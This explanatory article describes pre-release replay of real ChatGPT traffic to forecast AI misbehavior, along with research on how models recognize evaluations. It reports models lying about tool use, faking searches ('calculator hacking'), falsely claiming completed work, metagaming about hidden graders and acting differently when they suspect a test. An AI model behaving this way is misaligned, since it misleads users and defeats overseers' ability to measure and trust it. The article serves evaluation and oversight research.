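The researchers had registered a test of whether replay beats the assumption that nothing changes. It did not (p = 0.66). For each kind of misbehavior, they scored the forecast rate p against the actual rate θ with

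loss = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

where a lower loss is better. Being wrong by a factor of two costs far more for a common behavior than for a rare one, so a few behaviors largely decided the result.

| Answers per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
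| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |

Replay predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it wrongly predicted a large fall in fabricated facts. It also gave a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something.

The researchers point out that replay came closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for only three of the other nine. But those 11 are by definition the behaviors for which the old rate was a bad forecast. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change, so they can't know which forecast to trust.

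Replay did better at finding a new problem. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit of replayed answers would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in this traffic, so we don't know how many others such an audit would miss.

### Real requests, chosen for difficulty

The challenging prompts came from ChatGPT users too, so the two methods differ mainly in how OpenAI chose the conversations. A test set can therefore be unrepresentative even when real users wrote every request in it.

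Testing only on challenging prompts can even reverse the direction of a change between models. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe answers to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real traffic they fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, hateful content fell on both measures, by a factor of more than seven on the challenging prompts and about two in real traffic.

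A likely reason is that a prompt enters the set because an earlier model failed on it. A new model may handle those prompts well but fail on requests that earlier models handled well, and the set mostly leaves those requests out. Like red-team data, challenging prompts are useful for comparing models on difficult requests, but not for forecasting how often a model will fail in use.

### Where the errors came from

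A forecast can be wrong because people send different requests after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic after release. Any difference between those answers and its original answers to users must come from the replay conditions or from chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's answers to the old and new conversations isolates the effect of the change in requests.

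Most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. If those conditions had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a good forecast doesn't prove that both were small. The replayed requests were also only weeks or months old and came from users of a similar model.

The researchers suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from what ChatGPT uses, and they have since corrected this. Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and the original files and websites may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

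OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the tool simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

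OpenAI has kept using replay since. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, when GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. For coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, the judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42% of the time. But OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so that launch lacked the step that makes replay accountable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

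### When a model recognizes a test

Replay also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story, such as how a hidden grader might score an answer.

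| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 correctly identified nearly every traditional test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it misclassified as tests were largely from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

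A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes that nothing it does will have real consequences. Either way, an artificial request can change the behavior the test is supposed to measure, and reweighting can't correct this.

Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe earlier work in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sometimes mentioned a test in its reasoning, and this influenced how often it misbehaved. But they also found that metagaming increased over part of o3's training while misbehavior in several alignment tests stayed about as common as before. A developer who knows that a model recognized a test therefore can't tell from that alone whether the result overstates or understates how well the model behaves.

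Replayed traffic closely matched live traffic when GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, where the earlier answers were in its own style. But before a launch, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that differences in which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed to other models. Having the judging model rewrite up to the last nine messages didn't remove the effect.

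### What marks a test as a test

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test sessions from 333 real ones. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test session as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. The tests included many short questions, while the real sessions involved more coding, so the models may partly have recognized the type of task.

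Li and colleagues tried 20 versions of the question. Some cover traits similar to those that distinguish role-players from real users. One asks whether the person already seems to know what a good answer would look like, and another asks whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anyone. A third asks whether the conversation developed naturally, with informal wording and reactions to earlier answers. This third version was among the most useful for four of the six models whose selections were reported.

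Smaller models seem to rely more on format to recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models explain why they thought a request was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or details that looked made up, such as fake websites. In models with around 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved inferring the purpose of the request or remembering a known test. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but an analysis of which words affected the verdict in two of the models gave similar results.

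Removing the words that made requests look like tests changed the models' classification of 48% of the requests they had confidently classified as tests. Altering the models' internal activity as well raised this to about 71%, but then the developer is no longer testing quite the same model that users will get. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models it covers, a simple classifier could distinguish test requests from real ones using the model's internal activity.

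The writer's style can also reveal a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), text written in the style of AI researchers made models 13% to 27% more likely to report that they were being tested, even when the models' instructions said they were talking to real users. Researchers who write requests themselves may therefore reveal the test through their wording, even when the subject is ordinary.

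A simulated user doesn't always reveal that the conversation is a test, though. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the user and tools for another. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that the standard version could produce unrealistic users, suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake tool responses. They improved it by copying how the coding agent Claude Code works, then gave it tasks from their own staff's use of that agent.

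When models compared these simulated sessions with the real ones, most did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could identify simulated sessions in which the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Those sessions were probably recognizable because the task was contrived, since the same method had produced convincing sessions from ordinary tasks. The sessions involved coding, where users may say little, so a simulated person in distress could be much easier to recognize.

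### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. To test how much less accurate the resulting forecasts are, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

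*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. If the forecast from WildChat is that ten answers in 100,000 will contain some kind of misbehavior, the real figure could easily be one or 100. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to determine whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

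The forecasts were worst for behavior involving tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviors as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behavior in general, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The poor forecasts for these behaviors are unsurprising, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use.

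Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which helps graders recognize deception. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat requests to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven also had published scores from Petri, whose conversations are entirely synthetic, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for ranking models that differ a lot. The agreement is less surprising if newer models do better on both tests. It also doesn't show that either method can predict how often a model will misbehave.

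### What replay can't show

Replay ends after one answer, so it can't show how people react to the new model. The person in the recorded conversation was responding to the old model, perhaps correcting a mistake the new one wouldn't have made. If the new model flatters people more, the replay may contain a flattering answer, but not the worse decisions or growing attachment that could follow. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but that doesn't rule out harms that build up slowly, because the graders label only the last answer. For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 still describes long conversations with adversarial simulated users.

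Replay also depends on the next model's users resembling the last one's. A model that can do a new kind of work may attract people who never used ChatGPT before, whose requests can't appear in the old conversations. The data also leaves out current users who choose Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data. They may be discussing more private matters, and sampling more conversations from everyone else wouldn't make up for their absence.

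Replays can also miss very rare harms because the sample is usually too small to include them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a detection limit of about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. On a service with a hundred million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times daily.

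The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which failures seem likely, then adjusting the estimated failure rates to account for the oversampling. This could make rare failures easier to find, but developers still have to guess which conversations to sample. Replaying old conversations also can't reveal failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked if users had no reason to ask for those abilities. Developers still need red-teamers and invented scenarios for those cases, even though a model may recognize that it is being tested.
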